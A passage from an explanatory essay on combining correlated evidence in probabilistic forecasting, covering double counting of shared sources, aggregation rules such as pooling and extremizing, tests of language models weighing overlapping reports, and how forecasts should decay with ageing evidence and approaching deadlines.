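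To test this, Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of fictional companies from short, somewhat inaccurate memos. When Bara pooled the estimates as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate per memo, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. A formula that allowed for the shared memo kept this rate between 85% and 94%. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, both formulas reached 93%, so the number of estimates alone did not cause the drop.

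The model also tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. By Bara's estimates of the error variances, the memo alone would give an r of 0.33, and the shared misreadings raise it to 0.81. At that value, the model's estimates are worth at most 1.2 independent ones, however often it rereads the memo, compared with a limit of 3 without the shared misreadings.

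The formula for the effective number of independent reports is exact only in the normal model with equal correlations, so it is only approximate for reports such as a minister's remark, which is not a numerical estimate. For three agreeing yes-or-no reports, it is fairly close. It gives 1.88 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, compared with exact answers of 1.70 and 1.27 in the task above. The formula is less accurate for longer runs of agreement. At a correlation of 0.3, the source in that task is right 75% of the time. Even an endless series of unanimous reports could reveal only what the source believes, which is worth 1.8 independent reports, but the formula's limit is 3.3. The formula therefore probably overstates the value of unanimous yes-or-no reports.

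### Correlation neglect

People often treat correlated reports as independent even when they know exactly how the correlation arises. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked students in Bonn to guess how many items were in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. From these they could work out the other three estimates, so both groups had the same information.

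In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and their average, 7.75, was the best guess. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those numbers gives 9.88, because A's high estimate enters all four. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, more than halfway from the right answer to the naive one. (The true number happened to be 10, so the naive guess was closer on this occasion, which suggests how little a forecaster can learn about this mistake from a few outcomes.)

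The groups differed significantly, in the expected direction, in nine of the ten tasks. The students who saw averages earned about €2.70 less, nearly half of what a typical participant made from accurate guesses. Tripling the stakes made students spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 at normal stakes and 0.65 at high stakes, on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for A's influence and 1 means ignoring it. Few students were near the median, because most either corrected almost fully or averaged the numbers they saw.

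Apparently, many people can correct for a shared source once they notice it, and having more messages makes it harder to notice. With only two computers and one average, the bias disappeared, but that version was very easy because the average was itself the right answer. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers and added more messages that repeated the same two estimates, the bias came back. The calculation was no harder, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Another group received correlated messages in some tasks and independent ones in others, with instructions to watch which was which, and their bias was smaller by 0.25 on the same scale.

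Every student had passed a quiz on how the averages worked before starting. Newspaper readers get no such explanation and rarely know which stories come from the same press agency, so correlation neglect may well be worse outside the laboratory. It leads people to overreact, unlike the conservatism in the Michigan experiments, where people underreacted to independent draws. A forecaster could make both errors, underreacting to a new measurement and later overreacting to repeated reports of it.

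### Modelling the source or discounting its reports

The most accurate remedy is to model the source explicitly. The forecaster asks how probable the whole set of reports would be if the source believed "yes" and if it believed "no", and weights the two by how probable each belief is under the hypothesis:

P(reports | H) = P(source believes yes | H) × P(reports | source believes yes) + P(source believes no | H) × P(reports | source believes no)

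In the three-report task with a correlation of 0.3, the source is right 74.9% of the time and each reporter misreports its view 19.9% of the time. These figures reproduce the ratio of 2.9 exactly, but somebody has to supply them and know which reports share the source. A forecaster might be able to do that for a press agency with a long record, but hardly for an anonymous official.

A simpler remedy is to keep only one report per source. This is exact when the reports are verbatim copies, but otherwise it discards information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* measures the loss in a task with two independent sources and three reports from each. In the table, the error is the average squared distance from the exact probability, which is also the amount added to the expected Brier score.

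| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Error from counting all | Error from keeping the first | Error from counting the majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

When a source's three reports have a correlation of 0.3, keeping only the first is worse than counting all three as independent. Keeping only the first becomes the better choice somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Counting the majority view of each source's reports once takes hardly any more effort and does much better, because the first report may be the odd one out. If a source gives two "yes" reports and one "no", the "no" exactly cancels one "yes" and the other "yes" keeps its full weight. This holds at any correlation below 1, where splits are possible. The majority rule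 is therefore right when the reports split and wrong only when all three agree.

Tempering keeps every report but needs a discount factor, and the right factor changes as each report arrives. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.67 for two reports and 0.18 for ten. A fixed factor can do as much harm as deduplication. One rule in the same study counted each report as a fifth of an independent one. Its error was 0.042 when the reports were independent, and it still erred slightly on exact copies, because it counted three copies as three fifths of a report when together they are worth one. Tempering also shrinks the evidence from a source whose reports split, although that evidence needs no discount. If the forecaster applies one factor to every report, it weakens an independent measurement as much as the tenth retelling of a rumour. Some builders of forecasting systems fit the factor to past questions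 instead of guessing it.

### Telling language models to count each source once

The same study tested whether an instruction can stop language models from double counting. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. Some prompts also told the model to use only the earliest original report from each source.

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly every case. With it, they followed it perfectly, which added 0.044 to their expected Brier score in the cases where the reports were in fact independent. A perfect forecaster would have scored 0.133 on those cases, so the instruction made the score worse by about a third.

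The instruction had more mixed effects on weaker models. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction improved its score by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent but worsened it by almost the same amount when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay at the prior probability. The instruction improved its answers to independent reports by 0.014, even though the model hardly ever followed it except when the correct answer was the prior. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether the instruction improves its answers.

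A milder note caused a loss of at most 0.0002 for any of these four models at any level of correlation. It told the models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting, because copies add nothing and other reports from the same source add an amount that depends on how they came about. But with fully dependent reports, it also helped Haiku much less than the stronger note did, by 0.003 compared with 0.030. The prompts supplied all the relevant probabilities, so these results show how well the models can weigh a known overlap. With real news, a model would first have to discover the overlap, which could easily be harder.

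### When the correlation is unknown

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often have no idea how the errors are correlated. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997, gives them a combined estimate whose stated error is safe under any correlation. For two estimates of a single quantity, it takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of adding them:

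new precision = w × precision₁ + (1 − w) × precision₂, with w between 0 and 1

Covariance intersection averages the two estimates, weighting them by w × precision₁ and (1 − w) × precision₂. Suppose two studies estimate a doubling time at 4 and 5 months, each with a standard deviation of 1 month. If the studies are independent, the combined estimate is 4.5 months with a standard deviation of 0.71. Covariance intersection with equal weights also gives 4.5 but leaves the standard deviation at 1, which is correct if the two errors are perfectly correlated and too large otherwise. The method is guaranteed not to understate the combined error only if neither study understates its own.

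With a single quantity, the combined precision cannot exceed that of the better study, so the second study adds no confidence. The method is more useful when each source is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one report gives a ship's east–west position with a standard deviation of 1 km and its north–south position with one of 3 km, and another report has these standard deviations reversed. Weighting the reports equally gives a standard deviation of 1.34 km in both directions, which is a better overall fix than either report provides alone. If the reports were independent, combining them would justify 0.95 km.

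Applying the same kind of weighting to the finance minister's ten remarks would average their log likelihood ratios instead of adding them. The ten remarks would count as one, and the forecast would rise only from 10% to 12%. This is equivalent to tempering with the correlation set to 1.

In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff when the correlation between information sources is unknown. In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 if the patient has Covid and −20 if the patient has flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases, but no study has recorded how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone who coughs yields an average of 8.5 per patient,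 and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5, however the symptoms are correlated.

A doctor who assumed that the symptoms were independent would treat anyone with either one. This yields 8.75 if the assumption is right. In the worst case, every Covid patient with a fever also coughs and no flu patient has both symptoms, and the yield falls to 7.5. Going by the cough alone yields 8.5 in both cases. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two possible states and two possible actions, no rule guarantees a better worst-case result than using the best single source and ignoring the others.

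The single-source rule would be drastic advice for a forecaster. Ten eyewitnesses who have never met would count for no more than the most reliable of them, because the rule guards against the possibility that their errors are correlated in the most harmful way. With two states, a cautious decision-maker needs at most one fewer source than there are available actions, so one source is only guaranteed to be enough when there are two actions. If the doctor can also give a second treatment, designed for flu, the best guarantee comes from using the cough to decide on the first treatment and the fever to decide on the second. That guarantee is worth 17, compared with 15 from using either symptom for both decisions. A forecaster who can state any whole percentage has about a hundred actions, so this limit hardly restricts how many sources to use. The single-source rule suits an official who must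 either sound an alarm or stay silent, and who would be blamed for the worst case.

### When deduplication discards evidence

Counting reports from the same source only once is right when the first report determines what the later ones say, as when newspapers reprint an agency story. It discards evidence when the reporters add something of their own, for example by questioning the source separately or reading the same document independently, because a forecaster can then use each account to correct mistakes in the others.

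Under the normal formula, keeping one of n reports comes closer to the right answer on the log-odds scale than counting them all as independent once the correlation exceeds 1/(n + 1). That threshold is 0.25 for three reports and 0.09 for ten, so keeping one is usually the smaller error when there are many related reports. The error can still be large. At a correlation of 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones, so keeping only one discards four-fifths of the evidence.

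The wording of reports is a poor guide to how correlated they are. Bara proves that no rule based on content alone is correct for both copies and independent reports. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, both give the answer "yes" to a question with even prior odds. The probability of "yes" is then 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and 84% if it is independent. Since the reports look identical in both cases, any single estimate will be at least 7 percentage points off in one of them.

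Similar wording was a poor guide to shared sources in Bara's test of a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing how alike the explanations looked shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of memos behind the reports shifted it by only 0.04. A program like this would treat two honest witnesses as one source if they happened to use the same words, and would count a rumour twice if someone had rewritten it well.

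Knowing where each report came from helps much more, though even reports with separate origins can share a hidden cause, such as two surveys that miss the same group of people. When a second story relies on a source the forecaster has already counted, the forecaster can ask what its reporter would have written if the source had been wrong. Suppose two papers quote the same official on troop movements. The second story adds no evidence if the paper would have printed the quotation even if it were false, but it deserves some weight of its own if its reporter also telephoned the base and would have published a denial.

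## Using other forecasters' updates as evidence

A forecaster who follows a question for months will also see other people's forecasts change. Another person's probability combines their prior with all the news they have counted, much of which the forecaster may have counted too, so it would be a mistake to treat it as one more news item.

Suppose two forecasters share a prior of 20%, and each moves to 50% after some research. Each has gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so each must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the combined odds are 1/4 × 4 × 4, or 4:1, which is 80%. This is higher than either forecast because neither forecaster had seen the other's evidence. If they read the same article, the ratio of 4 counts only once, and the combined forecast is 50%.

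Adding the log-odds of the two forecasts would count the shared prior twice, so the formula subtracts it once:

combined log-odds = log-odds of A + log-odds of B − log-odds of the prior

Here the sum is 0 + 0 + 1.39, which again gives 80%. With n forecasters, we subtract the prior log odds n − 1 times. Leaving out the subtraction is the same as assuming a prior of 50%. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives the same rule as a formula for probabilities.

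The same subtraction works for other shared information. Suppose both forecasters read an article that justified 35% by itself, and each then moved to 50% on independent evidence. Subtracting the log-odds of 35% instead of 20% gives a combined forecast of 65%.

You can use the size of another forecaster's update even if you started from a different prior. Suppose you are at 30% and a colleague moves from 20% to 50% on evidence that is new to you and independent of yours. Her odds rose by a factor of 4, and multiplying your odds by the same factor takes you to 63%. If she moved because of an article you have already counted, or because she saw your own forecast go up, her update gives you no reason to move from 30%.

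The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes people who forecast in turn, each seeing one private signal and all the earlier forecasts. If they treat those forecasts as independent, a few early signals can dominate the group's opinion. The fourth person counts the first signal four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. The post's formula gives only ten for the tenth person, because it leaves out the repetition already contained in each forecast.

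### Judging how much forecasters share

Agreement between forecasters is a sign that they share information. In an invented example, two forecasters start at 20% and look for evidence that turns up with probability 80% if the event is coming and 20% if it is not. A forecaster who finds it rises to 50%, and one who doesn't drops to 6%. Both end at 50% in 32% of cases if they read the same article, but in only 16% if their evidence is independent. When both end at 50%, the event's probability is 50% if they read the same article and 80% if their evidence is independent. A reader who initially considered these two explanations equally likely should now consider the shared article twice as likely, and so end at 60%, below the midpoint of 65%.

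Levy and Razin proposed a related method in 2021. As *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) explains, the method finds the information structure that makes the observed forecasts most probable and uses it to combine them. With only these two explanations to choose from, it would select the shared article and give a forecast of 50%. In 2022 Levy and Razin studied the case in which the aggregator understands each source separately but not how the sources are correlated. De Oliveira and colleagues address the same problem.

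It may be easier to ask the forecasters. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) studies what an aggregator gains by asking each forecaster to predict the average of the others' forecasts. In the example above, a forecaster at 50% would expect the other's forecast to be 28% on average if they knew the other had looked independently, and 50% if they knew both had read the same article.

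Knowing exactly which evidence each forecaster saw is sometimes not enough to combine their forecasts correctly. Babichenko and Garber give an example with a prior of 50% and three independent signals that are each right 75% of the time. One forecaster sees the first and second signals, and the other sees the second and third. If both say 50%, the second signal may be "yes" and the other two "no", or the reverse. The right combined forecast is 25% in the first case and 75% in the second, but the two forecasters say 50% in both.

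A third forecaster who had seen only the second signal would solve the problem. Adding the first two forecasters' log-odds and subtracting the third's would always give the right answer, so the best weight for a well-informed forecaster can be negative. Babichenko and Garber prove that an aggregator can learn such weights from a long record of forecasts and outcomes, provided that different sets of signals always produce different forecasts and each forecaster keeps using the same sources. If the questions change over time, the aggregator also needs to know each question's prior.

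### Linear and logarithmic pools

Most groups average their forecasts. The linear pool averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. Both can give some forecasters more weight than others. With equal weights, forecasts of 1% and 50% combine to 25.5% in the linear pool and about 9% in the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool lets a confident forecaster move the group further, which is dangerous if the confidence is misplaced. For example, a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%.

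When forecasts change over time, the logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same result whether forecasters apply shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters are at 20% and 60%, and both then see a public report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities, ends at 67% if they pool first and 62% if they update first. The logarithmic pool gives 65% in either order, because the report adds 1.10 to each forecaster's log-odds and so to the average of their log-odds.

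Both pools suit forecasters who have the same evidence and make random mistakes in judging it, which is roughly the situation with repeated runs of one language model. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) argue that forecasters usually differ because they use different information. In that case, averages tend to be too close to 50%, even if every forecaster is calibrated.

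### Extremizing

Extremizing corrects an average by pushing it further from the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use this formula:

new forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

In the central example, the average is 50% and the prior is 20%. The right factor d is 1 if the forecasters read the same article and 2 if their evidence is independent. Neyman and Roughgarden recommend a compromise of 1.29 for two forecasters, which gives 59%. Their factor rises to 1.58 for seven forecasters and approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows.

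The table compares the rules when the prior is 20%.

| Rule | Forecasts of 50% and 50% | Forecasts of 30% and 60% | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add log-odds, subtract the prior | 80% | 72% | Evidence is independent |
| Add log-odds only | 50% | 39% | Evidence is independent and the prior is 50% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 45% | Evidence is shared |
| Logarithmic pool | 50% | 44% | Evidence is shared |
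| Extremize by 1.29 | 59% | 52% | Overlap is unknown |

Many extremizing rules push the average forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which can move it in the wrong direction. If two forecasters each go from 20% to 35% on independent evidence, the combined forecast should be 54%, but such a rule would put it below 35%.

Satopää and colleagues work out how much to extremize from how much the forecasters know and share. In their model, the event happens if the sum of many small pieces of positive and negative information is above zero. Each forecaster sees a fraction k of the pieces and shares a fraction s of those with any other forecaster. The model converts the forecasts to positions on a normal curve, averages them, and multiplies the average by

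m × √(1 − k) / √(1 − m × k), where m = n / [1 + (n − 1)s]

Here m has the same form as the effective number of items. Suppose ten forecasters each see 5% of the information and all say 60%. The combined forecast is 60% if their information overlaps completely, 68% if half of it overlaps, and 99.98% if none does. Assuming no overlap therefore risks a far too confident forecast for almost any real group.

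The model can estimate both fractions from the forecasts because well-informed forecasters tend to give more extreme probabilities and forecasters with shared information tend to agree. Satopää and colleagues tested it on 44 superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. On 123 events, the linear pool had a Brier score of 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128 and the model 0.123. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.152. But only 23 of the events happened, so the differences could easily be partly luck, and the model's built-in prior of 50% is a poor fit for events that happen this rarely.

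Satopää and colleagues also note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. The team's members discuss the question before forecasting, so each forecast already uses most of what the others know.

### Forecasters who neglect the base rate

The shared-prior correction works only if forecasters use the prior properly, and many people don't. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the forecast should be 41%, but people commonly answer 80%.

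When forecasters partly neglect the prior, they can help an aggregator who does not know it. Suppose each of the two forecasters in the central example gives the prior only half its proper weight on the log-odds scale. Each then reports 67% instead of 50%, and adding their log-odds gives the correct 80%. The two half-weighted priors add up to one full prior, so the aggregator does not have to subtract an extra copy. Kong and colleagues found that some rule can come close to the right answer in all such cases, although no rule can do so for two perfect Bayesians with an unknown prior.

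They then collected forecasts from people on tens of thousands of artificial problems. Some participants ignored the base rate, some used it correctly, and others reported little more than the base rate itself. Over the whole sample, the simple average beat the rules designed to correct for a shared base rate. Among forecasts that showed base rate neglect, some of those rules beat the simple average. A correction that is exact in theory can therefore make the combined forecast worse if the forecasters reason differently.

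### Guarantees when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes a forecast reveals nothing about the evidence behind it. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin after it has landed, and both forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) uses an equivalent example to prove that, without restrictions on the evidence, no rule for combining forecasts can guarantee a better result than ignoring them all and saying 50%.

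Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that a piece of evidence adds less when the group already has more. They measure how much a rule improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement available to someone with all the evidence. With two forecasters, following one at random guarantees 50% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.29 guarantees 76%. With seven, the guarantees are 14%, 25% and 31%. These are worst cases, so typical groups may do much better. If the prior is unknown, no rule can guarantee much more than averaging.

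Arieli and colleagues measure how much worse a rule's expected Brier score can be than that of someone with all the evidence. If one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows and more, averaging their forecasts can be 0.0625 worse, while the best rule is at most 0.0225 worse. For two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence, Arieli and colleagues use the average forecast as a guess at the prior and then subtract it. This rule is at most 0.0260 worse, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. Chen and colleagues use a form of logarithmic pool to reduce the worst case to 0.0226, which leaves almost no room for improvement with two such forecasters.

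The prior matters far more when there are many forecasters. Suppose ten people with independent evidence all say 50%. If they all started at 20%, the combined odds are 262,144 to 1 in favor of the event, but if they all started at 80%, the odds are 262,144 to 1 against it. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of such forecasters grows, no rule that uses only their forecasts can guarantee much more than always forecasting 50% does. It is therefore worth asking forecasters for their priors as well as their current forecasts.

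Those enormous odds also depend on the assumption that enough evidence would show whether the event will happen. Often it would only show how likely the event is. Chen and colleagues point out that weather forecasters study atmospheric conditions, which affect the chance of rain but don't determine whether it falls. Suppose conditions are either dry, with a 10% chance of rain, or wet, with a 60% chance, and the prior for rain is again 20%. A forecaster who says 50% must think wet conditions are 80% likely. If two forecasters reach this view independently, their combined evidence makes wet conditions 98% likely and rain 59% likely. The usual correction would give an 80% chance of rain, although even certainty about wet conditions would justify only 60%.

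Chen and colleagues' own rule adds at most 0.0255 to the expected Brier score in this setting, while the older rules they tested can add more than 0.03.

### Forecasts made at different times

Old forecasts keep a crowd's average too low after news has made an event more likely. Suppose 100 people put an event at 20%, and a report then justifies 50%. If 30 of them update to 50% and the rest don't return to the question, the average is 29%. As more people return over the following weeks, the average climbs towards 50%. A reader who took each rise as new evidence would be counting the same report repeatedly.

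The Good Judgment Project and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, both give newer forecasts more weight. The right amount depends on how much has happened since the old forecasts. As an invented example, suppose there are 29 old forecasts and one new one, and individual forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If the news since the old forecasts typically shifts the right answer by 1.1, the new forecast should get 55% of the weight. Five new forecasts should get 86% between them. If the news typically shifts the answer by only 0.2, the shares fall to 7% and 27%, not far above the 3% and 15% that equal weights would give. A fixed recency rule will therefore discard useful forecasts in a quiet month and react too slowly after a major announcement.

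Another option is to update old forecasts before averaging them. If someone left a forecast at 20% and later news has a likelihood ratio of 4, the updated forecast is 50%. But if a forecaster saw the news and deliberately stayed at 20%, this update would erase their judgment. A platform can tell outdated forecasts from deliberately unchanged ones only if it lets people confirm a forecast without changing it.

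### Averaging probabilities or combining evidence

Averaging is defensible because it doesn't require guessing how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, it did well in the experiment by Kong and colleagues, and it returns the shared probability when all members agree. Neyman and Roughgarden cite a proof that linear pooling, or weighted averaging, is the only rule that preserves unanimity and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The philosophers Moss and Pettigrew defend linear pooling, while others, including Dietrich, prefer a logarithmic version.

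Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) reply in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that probabilities alone leave out how much evidence each person has. Someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and someone who has seen 3 in 10 may both put the chance of heads at 30%, but ten more tosses should change the second person's estimate much more. Babic and colleagues would have the group list its evidence, remove duplicates and calculate one probability from what remains.

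In one example, two people at Netflix are judging a developer of television shows. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded, and puts the chance of success at 70%. Beatrice also knows eight, two of which succeeded, and puts it at 30%. Both began with a uniform prior, which counts as one extra success and one extra failure. They compare lists and find two shows in common, both failures. Together they know 14 shows with eight successes, so the group's probability is (8 + 1)/(14 + 2), or 56%. Averaging their two forecasts gives 50%, which is too low because it counts the shared failures twice.

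Three more failures would lower the group's forecast from 56% to 47%. If the group had begun with twice as much evidence in the same proportions, the same failures would lower it only to 51%. The average of the members' initial forecasts would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Babic and colleagues also prove that their rule gives the same answer whether people update before or after combining their evidence. The linear pool does not.

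The method requires people to share their evidence. If they can't, Babic and colleagues use the method to set limits on what the group may reasonably believe. If two people each forecast 50% from equal amounts of evidence, the group probability can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. It reaches 67% if both people have seen the same failures but different successes, because the group then has twice as many successes as failures. The 80% in the central example lies outside this range because that example is about a single hidden fact, while these limits apply to estimates of a success rate.

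This difference matters for Babic and colleagues' claim that a group can be more confident than any of its members. They imagine the heads of marketing, finance and operations each independently giving their company a 97% chance of breaking even. Since the three probably rely on different evidence, Babic and colleagues think the group should go above 97%. Starting from 50% and multiplying the likelihood ratios would give 99.997%. But if each executive had estimated a success rate from about 100 separate cases, Babic and colleagues' own method would give only 97.6%.

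The direction of the change depends on the prior. If the company breaks even in 97% of years and the executives found nothing unusual, the group's forecast should stay at 97%. If they all started at 99% and each independently found a reason to drop to 97%, the shared-prior correction lowers the group's forecast to 78%, below any individual forecast.

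## Ageing evidence, deadlines and missing news

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives a report from January the same weight in June as when it arrived. This is correct if the report concerns something that can't change, such as how a coin landed. But many forecasts depend on plans and policies, which do change. The months between reports are also informative, because the deadline gets closer and some news that could have appeared did not.

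### Evidence about a state that can change

In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders assured the world that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick pointed out that even an analyst who believed them should not have taken this as a permanent commitment, because governments reconsider their decisions. A hypothesis about current Soviet policy means something slightly different on 15 February than on 15 January, so the January evidence bears on it less. Zlotnick thought the analyst could either estimate at the outset how fast an item of evidence would lose its force, or rate the old items again from time to time.

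Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact rule for a state that has two possible values and switches between them with a fixed probability s in each period. The forecaster first lets the state drift:

probability after drift = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

The forecaster then multiplies the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. In an invented example, a government either has a plan to attack or has none, and switches between the two with probability 10% each month. After a month, a 90% forecast that the plan exists drifts to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A new report with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises it to 93%. Without the drift step, the report would have raised it to 96%.

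The drift step also limits how confident old evidence can make a forecast. With a switching probability of 10%, even the strongest evidence from last month can't justify a probability above 90% today, because it can't show what the government has decided since.

Exponential discounting is simpler: it multiplies the log-odds by a fixed factor in each period. Glaze and colleagues show that, with a factor of 1 − 2s (0.8 here), it comes close to the exact rule when the forecast is near 50%. A 60% forecast becomes 58% after a month under both methods. A 99% forecast becomes 89% under the exact rule but 97.5% under discounting, so discounting keeps far too much confidence in strong old evidence.

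The CIA's Office of Political Research used a cruder method. Schweitzer reports that it dropped the older ratings and recalculated each forecast from the analyst's original starting probabilities and a fixed span of recent evidence. It also updated the starting probabilities at intervals. The table shows what happens to a forecast when a single report raises it from 50% to 90% and no news follows.

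| Months since the report | Exact rule | Discounting by 0.8 a month | Fixed span of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 6 | 60% | 64% | 50% |

With a fixed span, the forecast can fall by 40 percentage points on a day when nothing happens. But nobody has to estimate how often governments change their minds, and one bad rating can't distort the forecast forever. When updating the starting probabilities, an analyst can easily count news twice, by raising a probability because of last month's news while that news is still inside the span.

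The exact forecast in the table drifts towards 50% only because the example makes both switches equally likely. If each month a government without a plan had a 3% chance of adopting one, and a government with a plan had a 20% chance of dropping it, the forecast would drift towards 3/(3 + 20), or 13%. If a convincing assurance had lowered it to 2%, it would rise back to 8% after three months. As evidence ages, the forecast should return towards the base rate, which for a rare event can mean falling almost to zero after an old alarm.

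People can learn roughly how quickly to discount old evidence. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, 48 people guessed which of two triangles had produced each star on a screen. They were not told the probability that the source would switch, which varied from 5% to 95% between blocks of trials. The switching probability that best explained each person's guesses correlated with the true one at 0.72. In a similar task, *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* found that 77% of participants did better than a rule that weighted all the evidence equally, and 88% did better than one that used only the latest item. These participants saw many switches, though, whereas someone who follows a single government may see one or two and will have to guess the rate.

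### Quiet months before a deadline

When a question asks whether something will happen by a given date, every quiet day uses up part of the time available. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it is constant at λ per month, the chance of getting through t months without the event is e^(−λt). A forecast of 40% over twelve months means that e^(−12λ) = 0.6, so λ is 0.043. After six quiet months, the chance that the event happens in the remaining six is

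1 − e^(−6λ) = 1 − √0.6 = 23%

For any forecast p, the updated forecast is 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T), where t is the time left and T is the original time.

This is an ordinary Bayesian update. The probability that the first six months will be quiet is 44% if the event is going to happen within the year and 100% if it is not. The silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which lowers the odds of the event from 2:3 (0.67) to 0.29.

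A forecaster who stays at 40% through those six months has in effect raised the forecast, since going from 23% back to 40% would take evidence with a ratio of 2.3. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) uses this idea to look for insider trading on the prediction market Polymarket. It calculates how far the price should have fallen as the deadline approached without the event, and treats a higher price than expected as a possible sign that some traders knew what was coming.

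The hazard is often far from constant. *Decay Functions*, a post on forecasting methods, contrasts a 30% chance spread evenly over two years with a 30% chance concentrated in the final month. After six quiet months, the first forecast should fall to 24% and the second should stay at 30%. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) found two groups of events in sixteen markets on regulatory decisions. Some events happened within two days of the market's opening, usually because they were scheduled announcements, and others took 30 to 170 days of formal deliberation, so a constant hazard fitted to all sixteen markets described neither group.

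If a question has several deadlines, their prices show how traders expect the hazard to change. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes 63 Polymarket contracts on when the United States would strike Iran. On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, traders put the chance at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. A constant hazard that reached 75% by 31 December would have given only 3% for the first week. If March had passed without a strike or any other news, the traders' figures implied that the forecast for 31 December should drop to (0.75 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or 32%, whereas the constant hazard would have left it at 70%.

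### Fixed and sliding windows

Schweitzer distinguished questions with a fixed date, such as whether a country would develop a nuclear capability by 1978, from those with a "sliding window", such as the Arab-Israeli series, which covered the next 30 days in every round. For a fixed date, he suggested that the coordinator could list the passage of time as an item of evidence for the analysts to rate. With a sliding window, the time available never shrinks, so quiet months matter only if they change the forecaster's view of the hazard.

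The next table shows both kinds of question after six months without news. Every row starts with a 40% chance over the first twelve months, and the numbers are invented.

| Hazard | By the original deadline | Within the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and known | 23% | 40% |
| Rising in proportion to elapsed time | 32% | 64% |
| Constant but unknown | 20% | 32% |

The rising hazard would suit a construction project, which becomes more likely to finish the longer the builders have been at work. The chance of no event by month t is then 0.6 raised to the power (t/12)². Six months without the event lower the probability that it happens by the original deadline, but raise the probability that it happens in the next twelve months. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore report opposite changes if one is forecasting for a fixed deadline and the other for a sliding window.

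In the last row, the forecaster is unsure whether the event has a 70% or a 10% chance per year, and initially gives the two equal weight. The quiet months lower the probability of the faster rate from 50% to 37%, so both forecasts fall further than they would with a known constant hazard. The effect can be much stronger. If there is a 42% chance that a rumoured project exists, and a 95% chance that a real one would succeed within the year, six quiet months cut the forecast for the original deadline from 40% to 11%.

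### Searches that find nothing

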